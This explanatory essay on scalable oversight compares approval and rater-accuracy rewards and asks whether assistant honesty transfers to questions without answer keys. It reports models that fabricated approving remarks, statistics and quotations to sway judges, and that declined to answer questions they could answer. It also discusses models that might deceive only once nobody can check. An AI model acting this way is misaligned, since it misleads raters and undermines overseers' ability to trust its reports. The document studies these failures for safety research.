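# Does AI assistance trained on questions with known answers stay honest and useful on questions without them?

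## How an assistant is rewarded for a correct verdict

Developers train large language models partly by having a person or a second model judge whether each answer is right, then making the approved kinds of answer more frequent. This works only while the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and judges miss more mistakes as models take on longer and more specialised work. Scalable oversight is the search for supervision that still works on such tasks. One idea is to give the judge an AI assistant that argues, quotes evidence or points out mistakes, and to reward the assistant whenever the judge reaches the right decision.

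The rater is the person or model who uses the assistance, and the rater's decision is the verdict. A rater is called a judge when it is a model whose decisions set a training reward. The trainer marks verdicts against an answer key, which holds the correct answers. A task with a key is a known-answer task, even though the rater never sees the key. An open question has no key at the time the rater needs help. People want assistance mostly on open questions, but trainers can compute the reward only on known-answer tasks, so the scheme depends on transfer, which means that behaviour learned on the training tasks carries over to other tasks.

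### One round of training

A round begins with a question *q* from the keyed set and a candidate answer *a*, which may be right or wrong. The assistant reads both and writes its assistance *s*. The rater reads the question, the candidate and the assistance, and returns a verdict *v*(*q*, *a*, *s*), which is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". The trainer then looks up *y*, which is 1 if the key marks the candidate as right and 0 if it does not, and pays the assistant a reward *r*:

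*r* = 1 if *v*(*q*, *a*, *s*) = *y*, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

This number is the rater-accuracy reward, and reinforcement learning uses it to train the assistant to give more of the kind of assistance that earned 1. The reward is the same for persuading a rater to reject a wrong answer as for persuading one to accept a right answer. The candidates need to include enough wrong answers for that to matter, because if nine in ten were right, an assistant that praised everything to a trusting rater would average 0.9. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this in its experiments on human advisers by assigning a lone adviser to the correct answer only half the time.

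Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested almost exactly this scheme in a side experiment at Google DeepMind. They froze a model that wrote solutions to mathematics problems and trained a second model to comment on those solutions for a judge, which was also frozen. The commenting model was rewarded when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to support correct solutions and refute incorrect ones. Its reward rose slowly. In a companion run, the same kind of model only had to classify the solutions itself, and it learned to do so reasonably well on problems it had not trained on. The model could therefore tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to give a clear training signal or that the judge changed its initial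 verdict too rarely, and they leave the cause to later work.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used an earlier, similar rule to train models to answer trivia questions for a listener model that accepted or rejected each answer. Like the formula, this rule ranked accepting a correct answer equal to rejecting an incorrect one. However, it ranked accepting an incorrect answer below rejecting a correct one, whereas the formula treats both mistakes alike.

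A verdict can also be a probability, as it was for the judges in Michael and colleagues' study. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who stays at 50% loses one point, and a judge who gives the correct answer only 1% loses more than six. A trainer could reward an assistant on the same scale.

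### Approval and accuracy

The usual alternative is an approval reward, *r* = *v*(*q*, *a*, *s*), which is 1 when the rater accepts the answer and 0 when the rater rejects it. It doesn't use *y*, so a trainer can apply it to any question.

A puzzle from the experiments of Kenton and colleagues shows what can go wrong when *y* is missing. Over the course of a day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 is done by lunch. A model answered 128. Its solution counted the 2⁷ possible selections of letters 1 to 7 still in the pile and assumed that letter 9 then arrives and is typed first. But letter 9 may already be typed by lunch, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some or all of the old letters. With *k* old letters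 left there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 selections gives 704. The judge accepted the model's write-up, which repeatedly called the logic sound and included made-up approving remarks from a critic and from the judge.

So *v* = 1 and *y* = 0. The approval reward is 1 and the rater-accuracy reward is 0. If the write-up had pointed to the missing cases and led the judge to reject 128, the approval reward would have been 0 and the rater-accuracy reward 1.

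| Candidate answer | Rater's verdict | Approval reward | Rater-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepts | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards differ only on wrong answers, where judges usually make most of their errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that in 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70% of judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. An approval reward reinforces the assistant's behavior each time this happens. In the single-model training that produced the letter puzzle, reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. This is an example of reward hacking, which means gaining reward through flaws in how the trainer computes it.

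People can also be persuaded to accept wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on an automatic imitation of human preferences, then gave paid evaluators three minutes to check each of its answers to reading questions. Training raised the approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about the finances of open-access journals because of its statistics, which Wen and colleagues say the model made up.

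### Where answer keys come from

A task suits the rater-accuracy reward if somebody knows the answer and the rater cannot find it alone. A trainer can meet both conditions with reading questions by hiding the text from the rater. In this hidden-passage task, the assistant sees the passage, while the rater sees only the question and whatever the assistant shows. Michael and colleagues did this with science-fiction stories. In their two-sided debates, advisers could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, so a round exposed less than 2% of a typical story. In 91% of the debates, the judge started within five points of even odds, which suggests that guessing from general knowledge was close to useless.

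Those stories came from *QuALITY* (2021), by Pang, Parrish and colleagues, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of the later experiments also use it. Hired writers read a passage and wrote ten questions, each with four options. One asks what a character named Russell fears most, and the keyed answer is being lost and alone. Three to five readers then answered each question without a time limit, and a majority vote, which included the writer's own label, set the answer key. Pang and colleagues threw out questions without a clear majority and questions that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. They also gave five other people 45 seconds with each text and put the questions that most of them got wrong into a hard subset, which makes up half the dataset. The whole process cost $9.10 a question. When new readers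 answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, so some of the keyed answers are probably arguable.

Solved mathematics problems take less work to grade, because a program can compare the final number with the stored answer. Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Their check covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct.

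In programming, trainers can write the answer key themselves. Jan Leike, who had worked on this at OpenAI, described the method in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Someone takes a model's answer to a coding task, inserts a bug and records it. Nobody needs to know how good the original code was, since the altered version is very likely worse. Leike said the difficulty is making the inserted bugs resemble natural ones.

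Exams written by specialists are another source of questions with known answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and it includes an answer key.

### Sandwiching

An early test of whether AI help makes non-experts more accurate also used exam questions and QuALITY. It followed a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The design needs a model that knows more about a task than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants work with the model without expert help, and experts assess their performance only at the end.

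In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, using stored answers instead of live experts. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. On QuALITY they had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The results exclude one unusually strong participant from each group of five.

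| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The teams did better than either the participants or the model alone, but stayed well below the experts. They were also overconfident. When the pooled votes of the four MMLU participants gave an answer the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every question so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, which isn't possible on questions without known answers.

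The experiment used the answer key only to score the teams, not to train the assistant, which had been through ordinary training on human preferences. The figures are also out of date, because current models reach expert level on exams like MMLU unaided and would no longer fall between non-experts and experts on the same questions. Leike expects the design itself to stop working eventually, when there is nobody more capable than the model left to hire.

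### Questions without a key

Some questions are open because establishing the answer costs too much, such as whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a very long series of actions, or whether a summary of a thousand pages is faithful to them. A few specialists with unlimited time could answer these questions, but Wen and colleagues point out that labels of this quality are too expensive for large-scale training. A trainer could still pay for correct answers to a small sample and check the assistance against those.

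Other questions can't be answered until much later. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Nobody in 1870 could have supplied an answer key for an assistant helping a physicist judge whether the aether existed. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about similar questions in AI safety, where people may learn that a system was unsafe to release only when it causes an accident.

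Some questions also have no shared standard of correctness, such as how to trade one value against another. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm, since people easily recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can spell out exactly what makes it one. The hard cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement also errs systematically. If there is truly no standard, the formula has no *y* to look up, now or later, and it is unclear what an accurate verdict would be.

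Datasets with answer keys tend to hide this problem. Some of the questions Michael and colleagues used were ambiguous or faulty, and the researchers told their judges to pick whatever the question writer had marked as correct. That turns a dispute about interpretation into a factual question about which answer the writer chose. A user asking their own question has purposes and circumstances that no dataset has recorded.

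### Usefulness and honesty

Assistance is useful if it makes the rater's verdicts more accurate than they would be without it. Writing *P* for probability and ∅ for no assistance, its usefulness on a given question is

*P*(*v*(*q*, *a*, *s*) = *y*) − *P*(*v*(*q*, *a*, ∅) = *y*).

The assistant cannot influence the second term, so anything that raises its expected reward on a question raises its usefulness on that question by the same amount. Assistance is honest if it reports what the assistant believes, including its doubts. The formula does not measure this, so it rewards honesty only to the extent that honesty leads to correct verdicts.

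Honesty and usefulness can fail separately. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic in a two-sided debate invented quotations from the solutions it attacked, and the judge was easily swayed. If the solution was in fact wrong, swaying the judge this way would produce the correct verdict and earn the full rater-accuracy reward. Lying can also backfire. In at least one case that Michael and colleagues report, a debater defending the correct answer decided to lie, and the judge chose the wrong one. Leike described the opposite failure in work on school mathematics. A model rewarded only for solving problems correctly, with no intent to mislead, wrote solutions that people found harder to check as training went on, and their verdicts became less accurate.

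Researchers need tasks on which to test whether usefulness and honesty transfer. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike asked for tasks that come from the real world, that people cannot judge unaided, and that have some ground truth. He called finding tasks with all three properties "the whole problem". Training on easier tasks and hoping the results carry over does not avoid this problem, because nobody can directly measure how the assistant then performs on the hard ones, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Some rewards need no answer key, but checking that they work raises the same difficulty. Kenton and colleagues observe that if trainers had an answer key for the open questions, they would use it and would not need transfer.

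## Theoretical arguments about transfer

Let *K* be the set of questions with answer keys, on which trainers can compute the rater-accuracy reward, and let *O* be the set of open questions. A policy, written π, is the assistant's rule for turning a question and a candidate answer into assistance. Training searches for a policy with a high average reward on *K*:

*J*(π) = the average of *r* over the questions in *K* when the assistant follows π.

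Questions in *O* contribute nothing to *J*. If two policies lead the rater to the same verdicts throughout *K*, they score the same, even if one helps with open questions and the other misleads people about them. Adding more questions of the same kind to *K* doesn't separate the two policies. Which one the assistant ends up with depends on things other than the reward, such as what the model learned earlier and which policies the training procedure finds most easily.

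### Policies that agree wherever there is a key

On questions without known answers, a capable model may keep giving the answers that people would give. This is a more realistic worry than that it will start producing nonsense, which is unlikely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say about it. Both rules fit the training labels perfectly, and they give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

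The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives another example. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report things it knows and people cannot observe.) In one case a diamond is still on its pedestal, and in the other it is gone, but everything people can observe looks the same in both. When asked whether the diamond is still there, a model that simulates a human answers yes both times, while a model that reports its own knowledge answers yes in the first case and no in the second.

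Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method does not favour any of the agents that perform perfectly in training. Such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. Real training methods do favour some agents, because they reach some solutions much more easily than others. The result also covers only methods that depend on the agent's behaviour and not on its internal workings.

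Their agent also answers questions directly, whereas an assistant has to persuade a rater. The argument applies most simply if the rater always follows the advice, because the advice then determines the verdict. Their definition of honesty is narrower than the one used for assistance here. An answer counts as honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, so an assistant could meet the definition while hiding whether it was 51% or 99% sure.

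### Mistakes in the key

So far the answer key has been perfect, and the competing policies have scored equally. Mistakes in the key can make the worse policy score higher. Suppose *K* has 1,000 questions, 20 of the key's answers are wrong, and the rater always follows the assistant's advice. The model can answer all 1,000 questions correctly and can also predict what the key's authors believed. Under the *truth policy*, the assistant leads the rater to the model's best estimate of the truth. Under the *author policy*, it leads the rater to what the key's authors believed.

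The truth policy earns the reward 980 times, because it contradicts the key on the 20 questions where the key is wrong. The author policy earns it all 1,000 times. Both policies then face 1,000 open questions, on which the authors' beliefs are right 60% of the time and the model's are right 85% of the time.

| Policy | Rewards on 1,000 keyed questions | Correct verdicts on 1,000 open questions |
|---|---|---|
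| Truth policy | 980 | 850 |
| Author policy | 1,000 | 600 |

The policy with the better training score produces 250 fewer correct verdicts, and nobody can see the difference at the time.

The author policy gains from a mistake only if the model can predict it. If all 20 wrong keys were random slips, the authors' beliefs would have been right, and both policies would score 980. If 8 came from a misconception that the authors shared and 12 were slips, the author policy would score 988. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, names predictable errors as one of two reasons for concern in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that always earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Real training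 stops well short of the highest possible reward, so an advantage of 20 questions in 1,000 may or may not be enough to determine what the model learns.

Ordinary ways of making answer keys can leave predictable mistakes in place. QuALITY's majority vote, for example, removes one reader's slip but keeps a misreading that most readers share. Most readers are rarely wrong about what happens in a story, so this matters little there, but it would matter more on a scientific question where the specialists share a mistaken theory.

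The discussion of *A problem and three ideas* suggests a partial remedy, which is to judge an answer only when the comparison is clear-cut. If the trainer managed to drop all 20 faulty questions, both policies would score 980 out of 980. That would remove the penalty for telling the truth without giving the truth policy any advantage. The filter would also throw out many of the questions on which experts hesitate, and those are probably the ones most like open questions.

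### A bound on the error

Statistical learning theory has studied a similar problem for classifiers, which are rules that sort cases into categories. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' email and then has to work for a new user. In the paper's terms, the training labels come from the source domain, and people will use the classifier on the target domain. Here the source is *K* and the target is *O*. If the rater always follows the advice, every policy amounts to a classifier that marks candidate answers as right or wrong.

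Write *h* for a classifier, ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) for its error rate on the source and ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) for its error rate on the target. Then

ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½*d* + λ.

The term *d* measures the difference between the source and target domains, based on how often the classifiers that training could produce disagree with each other. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs, is ½*d*. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can reach. Estimating *d* from samples adds a further term for sampling error.

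The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the classifier with the lowest total error.

1. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) is at most ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most ½*d* higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*\*).

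Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

In the invented example, suppose that training could produce only the truth policy and the author policy, and that the model is right on every open question that the authors get right. The policies then disagree on 2% of *K* and 25% of *O*, so ½*d* is 0.23. The truth policy's total error is 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and the author policy's is 0 + 0.40 = 0.40, so λ is 0.17.

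| Policy | Source error | ½*d* | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth policy | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Author policy | 0 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The bound holds for both policies, but it's lower for the author policy, which is the worse one. All the classifiers share the same *d* and λ, so their bounds differ only in source error, and the author policy has the lower source error.

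A trainer who had only the answer keys and the text of the open questions could work out most of this table. The trainer can measure *d* without any answers by running both policies on both sets of questions and counting the disagreements. When there are too many classifiers to compare in pairs, Ben-David and colleagues approximate the divergence by training another classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If it can barely tell them apart, the domains are close.

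The trainer could not calculate λ, because it includes an error rate on the target. Suppose the authors were right on 85% of the open questions and the model on 60%, and they still disagreed on 25%. Everything the trainer can observe would stay the same, but the author policy would now be the better one and λ would be 0.15. The trainer could tell these situations apart only with answers to the open questions.

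They treated λ as negligible in their experiments, where they trained classifiers to recognise favourable and unfavourable Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books or kitchenware, and tested them on reviews of clothing. A single good classifier probably exists for all of these, because words of praise are mostly the same whatever the product. This is a judgement about the subject matter, and a trainer could reasonably make the same judgement about an assistant that moves from one set of short stories to another. It would be much harder to defend for an assistant that moves from school mathematics to the question of whether an AI system is safe to release.

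Making the keyed questions look more like the open ones reduces only *d*. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that bringing the samples closer can fail if no classifier does well on both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues that λ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the bound very loose. The paper replaces λ with the distance between the rules that assign correct labels in the two domains. This can tighten the bound, but measuring the distance still requires the correct labels in the target domain.

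Even a limited number of target answers can be very valuable. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much weight to give source and target examples when a trainer has some of each. With settings close to those of their review experiments, having 3,130 labelled target examples made any amount of source data useless. Those settings are for simple classifiers that count 1,600 words and phrases, so the figure doesn't carry over to large language models. The theory also assumes fixed collections of questions and a set of classifiers with limited flexibility. It gives no usable error rate for an AI assistant, but it does show that optimism about transfer depends on λ.

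### Why honest reporting might win anyway

The argument for transfer starts with what a model learns before it is trained to assist. To predict text about medicine or geography, a model must learn many facts, and it may well represent internally whether a statement is true. Honest reporting would then need only a link between that representation and the model's answers, and the same link would work for every subject. The author policy seems to need more, because the model has to work out both what is true and what particular people would get wrong. If training favours the simplest rule that fits the key, and the key is accurate enough for honesty to fit, honest reporting has an advantage over the author policy even though the two tie in *J*.

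Christiano calls honest reporting to the best of the model's ability the "intended policy" and writes that it may be natural for a model to learn. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he concluded that a large fraction of the optimists expect to find a way to get capable models to generalise like this. He also thinks honest reports are more likely to transfer than good decisions, because reporting is the same task on every subject, while no single rule produces good decisions everywhere.

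He calls the rival the "instrumental policy". A model that follows it answers well only because good answers score well, and it starts answering badly once they no longer do. The author policy is one form of it, and may also be easy to learn. Language models spend most of their training predicting what people write, so they already have the machinery for predicting what an author would put in an answer key. Honest reporting may require new machinery to turn the model's knowledge into human terms. According to *A problem and three ideas*, a model that predicts human answers and a model that predicts true ones would share almost all of their computation, so neither is likely to be much simpler than the other.

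*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* argues that honesty could be the more complicated rule even for a model with no ready-made predictor of people. The model's concepts may not match human ones, and it may lack even one as ordinary as "tree". To answer a question about trees, it would have to translate, and the simplest method may be to generate what a person would observe, such as a video, and then work out what a person would conclude from it. This fails when the observations are misleading, as they are with the missing diamond. The Alignment Research Center suggests rewarding models whose answers vary more, because a simulated human gives the same answer in cases that look alike. But variety doesn't guarantee that answers are true, since a model could also vary its answers by drawing distinctions that don't exist.

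The argument from simplicity is therefore strongest where the model and the rater share the same concepts and misleading evidence is rare. Questions about stories and school mathematics fit this description fairly well, but they already have answer keys. The argument is weaker where the model understands things that people have no words for. How a given model behaves is an empirical question, and Christiano suggested a way to study it.

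### Christiano's proposed experiment

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) uses translation as its test case. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned to predict both English and French text, so it must have learned a good deal about what French sentences mean. A trainer wants it to answer questions in English about those sentences. The trainer can check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about definitions in a dictionary, but cannot judge tone. The test is whether a model trained on grammar and definitions also answers truthfully when asked if a speaker sounds angry or sad.

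Christiano credits a talk by the researcher John Schulman for the idea of drawing this as a grid in which one cell has no supervision:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Not trained |

In the experiment, bilingual speakers supply or mark answers about grammar and definitions during training, and judge answers about tone only after training. The categories may differ in difficulty, so Christiano recommends comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not. The categories could also be languages (training on German and Spanish, then testing on French) or reading levels (training up to eighth grade, then testing at college level).

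The model already uses tone to predict text, so wrong answers about tone would suggest that it fails to report what it knows. Most tests of generalisation mix such failures with ignorance. This test may not fully separate them either, because, as another commenter on the post pointed out, a model may have only a partial grasp of tone or may not know exactly what people mean by the word. Training on correct answers would then teach it something new as well as making it report what it knew. The commenter imagined two models that each give incoherent answers 10% of the time. The one trained on correct answers also gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and the other does so 17% of the time. It would be hard to tell how much of that gap was due to dishonesty. Christiano said he would tentatively count such a result as negative.

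#### Training for plausibility and coherence

Christiano's main suggestion for making transfer more likely is the middle row of the grid. People who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can still recognise what sort of answer they want. If they ask whether a writer is angry or sad, a reply that *en colère* means "angry" doesn't answer the question. A reply that the word *fin* suggests sadness is the right kind of answer, whether or not it's correct. A trainer can therefore reward plausible answers about tone without having an answer key.

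Trainers can add checks for coherence, such as comparing the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning or asking about the same expression in several contexts. These checks rule out models that go completely wrong on the new category, leaving models that tell the truth and models that have become good at making things up. Since training has already forced the model to be accurate about grammar and definitions, Christiano hopes that telling the truth everywhere will be the easiest thing for it to learn.

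#### Why a few large jumps matter

Machine-learning systems usually generalise best from many similar examples, but Christiano wants experiments with only three to five categories of questions because he thinks the real problem has similarly few. He divides questions into those that people can answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those that careful people get wrong unless a very thorough analysis catches the mistake, and those that people never get right. Trainers can supply accurate answers for all but the last kind. The model can therefore learn from only two increases in difficulty, from quick answers to careful thought and from careful thought to thorough analysis, before it has to answer questions where nobody can check its answers.

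Another million quick questions would add no further jump between categories, although Christiano allows that variety within a category may help. *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly criticises the usual distinction between cases inside and outside the training data, arguing that how far outside a case lies, and in what ways, is crucial. A trainer who tests the assistant on a random held-out sample of the 1,000 questions with known answers learns whether it has memorised answers, but nothing about how it handles jumps between categories.

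Christiano worries most that the translation experiment could succeed too easily. Text from the internet contains many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing false ones, so a model might do well by imitating that text. No such text exists for things that no human knows. He suggests repeating the test with a system that plays Go or StarCraft and learns to explain the game in English without having read about it.

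#### Two predictions

Christiano expected that training on two categories alone would not produce accurate answers in the third, and thought that training for plausibility would improve the odds a lot. He put the chance of a strong positive result on translation at about 50%. Such a result would impress him because the task differs considerably from the models' earlier training. He expected any failures by models like GPT-3 to have ordinary causes, since he thought the instrumental policy would become a severe problem only later. However, he was sceptical that more capable models would generalise better simply because they are smarter. The experiment already uses subjects the model understands, so a lack of ability would not explain a failure.

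A critic in the comments roughly estimated the chance of a negative result at more than 80%. The critic expected the model to get many answers right and impress people, but also to give some plausible wrong answers, and more of them than a model trained directly on tone. The critic thought using such a model for important decisions would be irresponsible. Training for plausibility could even make matters worse by hiding the remaining mistakes. In the critic's view, rewarding people's impressions has generally produced answers that make a good impression, and a model can be coherent at any level of accuracy.

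Christiano replied that researchers had not seriously tried the method he had in mind, which puts many checks on each answer. Each check rules out some ways of being wrong, and passing all of them would require the model to understand what people mean by the words. He thought only a few very different policies might survive, and that telling the truth was perhaps the easiest of them to learn. The critic expected a continuous range of policies to survive, from completely honest to frequently wrong. The numbers also depend partly on what counts as success. By the critic's standard, an assistant that is right 90% of the time on tone fails if direct training would have made it right 95% of the time. Christiano sets an even stricter standard for a method meant to work however capable models become, requiring its answers to reflect everything the model knows.

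The two agreed that a negative result would count against relying on transfer but not against scalable oversight in general. The critic hoped that good AI assistance would leave few or no questions that people could never judge. But assistants trained only on answer keys can't support that hope by themselves, because it is uncertain whether they stay honest on harder questions, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Researchers have since run experiments that fill in grids of this kind.

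### Behaving differently where nobody can check

The author policy fails on open questions because it reproduces human mistakes. A model might also give true answers to keyed questions but behave differently when it detects that nobody has the answer. This policy does as well on *K* as the truth policy. Its errors could be more harmful than the authors' honest mistakes, because they could all favour the model's own aims.

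In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (2023) discusses a risk of weak-to-strong generalisation, a method he had just worked on at OpenAI. Trainers using this method train a strong model on labels that are less accurate than the answers it could give. They hope it will learn the idea of truth from questions that people can answer and apply it to questions that they can't. Leike writes that using the method without any correct answers for comparison requires a "leap of faith on generalization". Trainers may have plenty of evidence from other settings and be able to check a few cases at great expense. But he expects superhuman models to understand when people are taking this leap, which would make it a particularly natural moment for a model to turn against them.

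For this to happen, a model has to recognise the situation and have some reason to exploit it. Recognition seems easier. A question about a short story with four listed options doesn't look much like a question about whether a new AI system is safe, and a model with broad knowledge can usually distinguish settled questions from open ones. Researchers have measured how often current models recognise that they are in a test. Recognition alone does no harm, because an honest model has no reason to change its answers when it recognises that nobody can check them. Leike does not estimate in his post how likely a model is to have a hidden aim. Christiano expects a simple habit of telling people what they want to hear to appear much earlier, since it requires neither long-term planning nor an understanding of how training works.

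This possibility also limits what Christiano's grid can establish. In every such experiment, the researchers have the answers to the category they hold back. A model that can distinguish these questions from ones whose answers researchers lack could answer honestly in the experiment and dishonestly afterwards. *Giving AIs safe motivations* makes a similar argument about moving from inputs on which researchers can test a model safely to inputs on which a failure would be dangerous. It argues that if researchers could be sure the model was not trying to hide problems from them, the remaining work would be much easier, because they could study similar transitions among safe inputs. Tests with held-out answers therefore provide good evidence about a model that makes honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about one that is waiting to deceive researchers when they can no longer check its answers.

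Leike says he is not a fan of taking the leap, but he still considers weak-to-strong generalisation extremely useful. It could reduce human labelling. For example, people might judge a set of debates between AIs, and a strong model could learn from those judgements to judge new debates. Trainers might also use it where judging an answer is no easier than producing one, where labels are very scarce, or where conditions in use differ from those in training. He notes that generalising to new conditions is quite different from learning from weak labels, although similar techniques could apply. Open questions usually involve both weak labels and new conditions.

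Leike also proposes combining the method with scalable oversight so that one checks the other. Trainers could train their best model with scalable oversight, then have a second model that generalises from human labels assess it. Or they could train a model on rewards from the generalising model and ask people with AI assistants to look for problems in its behaviour. He lists the method among several ways of testing a model's claims for consistency, which together make a lie harder to sustain. A failure of transfer does less harm in these roles, because people look more closely when two methods disagree and no judgement depends on the generalisation alone. But many of his combinations still use the generalising model to set rewards, and when he wrote, his team had not yet studied how reliable such a model remains once another model is training to score highly against it.

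## Experiments rewarding a listener's accuracy

Apart from the side experiment at Google DeepMind, the closest tests of the rater-accuracy reward are two studies from 2024. In both, training depends on what a listener, acting as the rater, concludes from a model's text with almost nothing else to go on. The model helps by conveying how likely its answer is to be right, either in words ("I'm 70% sure") or through tone and detail, whereas assistants in other experiments criticise or explain answers. This help is limited, but it bears directly on honesty because an honest assistant has to report its doubts. Both studies used models that are now much less capable than newer ones.

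### Accepting or rejecting trivia answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used two language models, a speaker and a listener, to build the training data for their method, LACIE. The speaker, Mistral-7B, generated ten short responses to each of 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions. A program checked the answer in each response against a list of accepted wordings. The listener, also Mistral-7B, then gave a probability of accepting each response. A probability above 0.66, the median over the training data, counted as acceptance.

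The listener had to judge how sure the speaker sounded, not whether the answer was right. The researchers told it to pretend to know nothing about the world, but it still accepted most answers that the same model had written. They therefore replaced the answer in the text with a placeholder. For example, the listener might read that the speaker is 100% sure who wrote *Paradise Lost*, without seeing the name.

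They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

| Speaker's answer | Listener's verdict | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Joint best |
| Incorrect | Rejects | Joint best |
| Correct | Rejects | Third |
| Incorrect | Accepts | Worst |

The speaker was trained on 13,785 pairs, each made up of two responses to the same question, with one ranked above the other. Training made the speaker more likely to write the higher-ranked response.

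Five human listeners judged answers to 100 new trivia questions, some from the original speaker and some from the trained one. The task was presented as a game with the speaker as a teammate. Points followed the same ranking: 1 for a correct judgment, −0.5 for rejecting a correct answer and −1 for accepting an incorrect one. The researchers excluded cases in which the listener already knew the answer.

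| | Original speaker | Trained speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Incorrect answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Share of verdicts that were right | 52% | 69% |

People accepted 47% fewer incorrect answers from the trained speaker than from the original. Each speaker gave 37 correct answers in the cases that counted, so the improvement came from how the responses were worded, not from better answers. A person who rejected every answer would have been right about 53% of the time with either speaker. People did no better than that with the original speaker, but did about 16 percentage points better with the trained one. The sample is small, but the difference in wrongly accepted answers is statistically significant.

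Tests with the simulated listener gave similar results for larger speakers. One measure is the chance that the listener gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 means the listener can't tell them apart. For Llama3-70B, training raised the score from 0.53 to 0.80. Training the same model only to prefer correct answers, with no listener, raised it to 0.65.

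The trained Mistral speaker also declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%, although none of the responses in its training data declined to answer. It mostly declined where it was likely to be wrong. The original speaker had been right on 33% of those questions and on 62% of the rest. But the trained speaker also declined many questions that the original had got right. For example, when asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original speaker correctly named "Upside Down", while the trained one said it wasn't familiar with her work.

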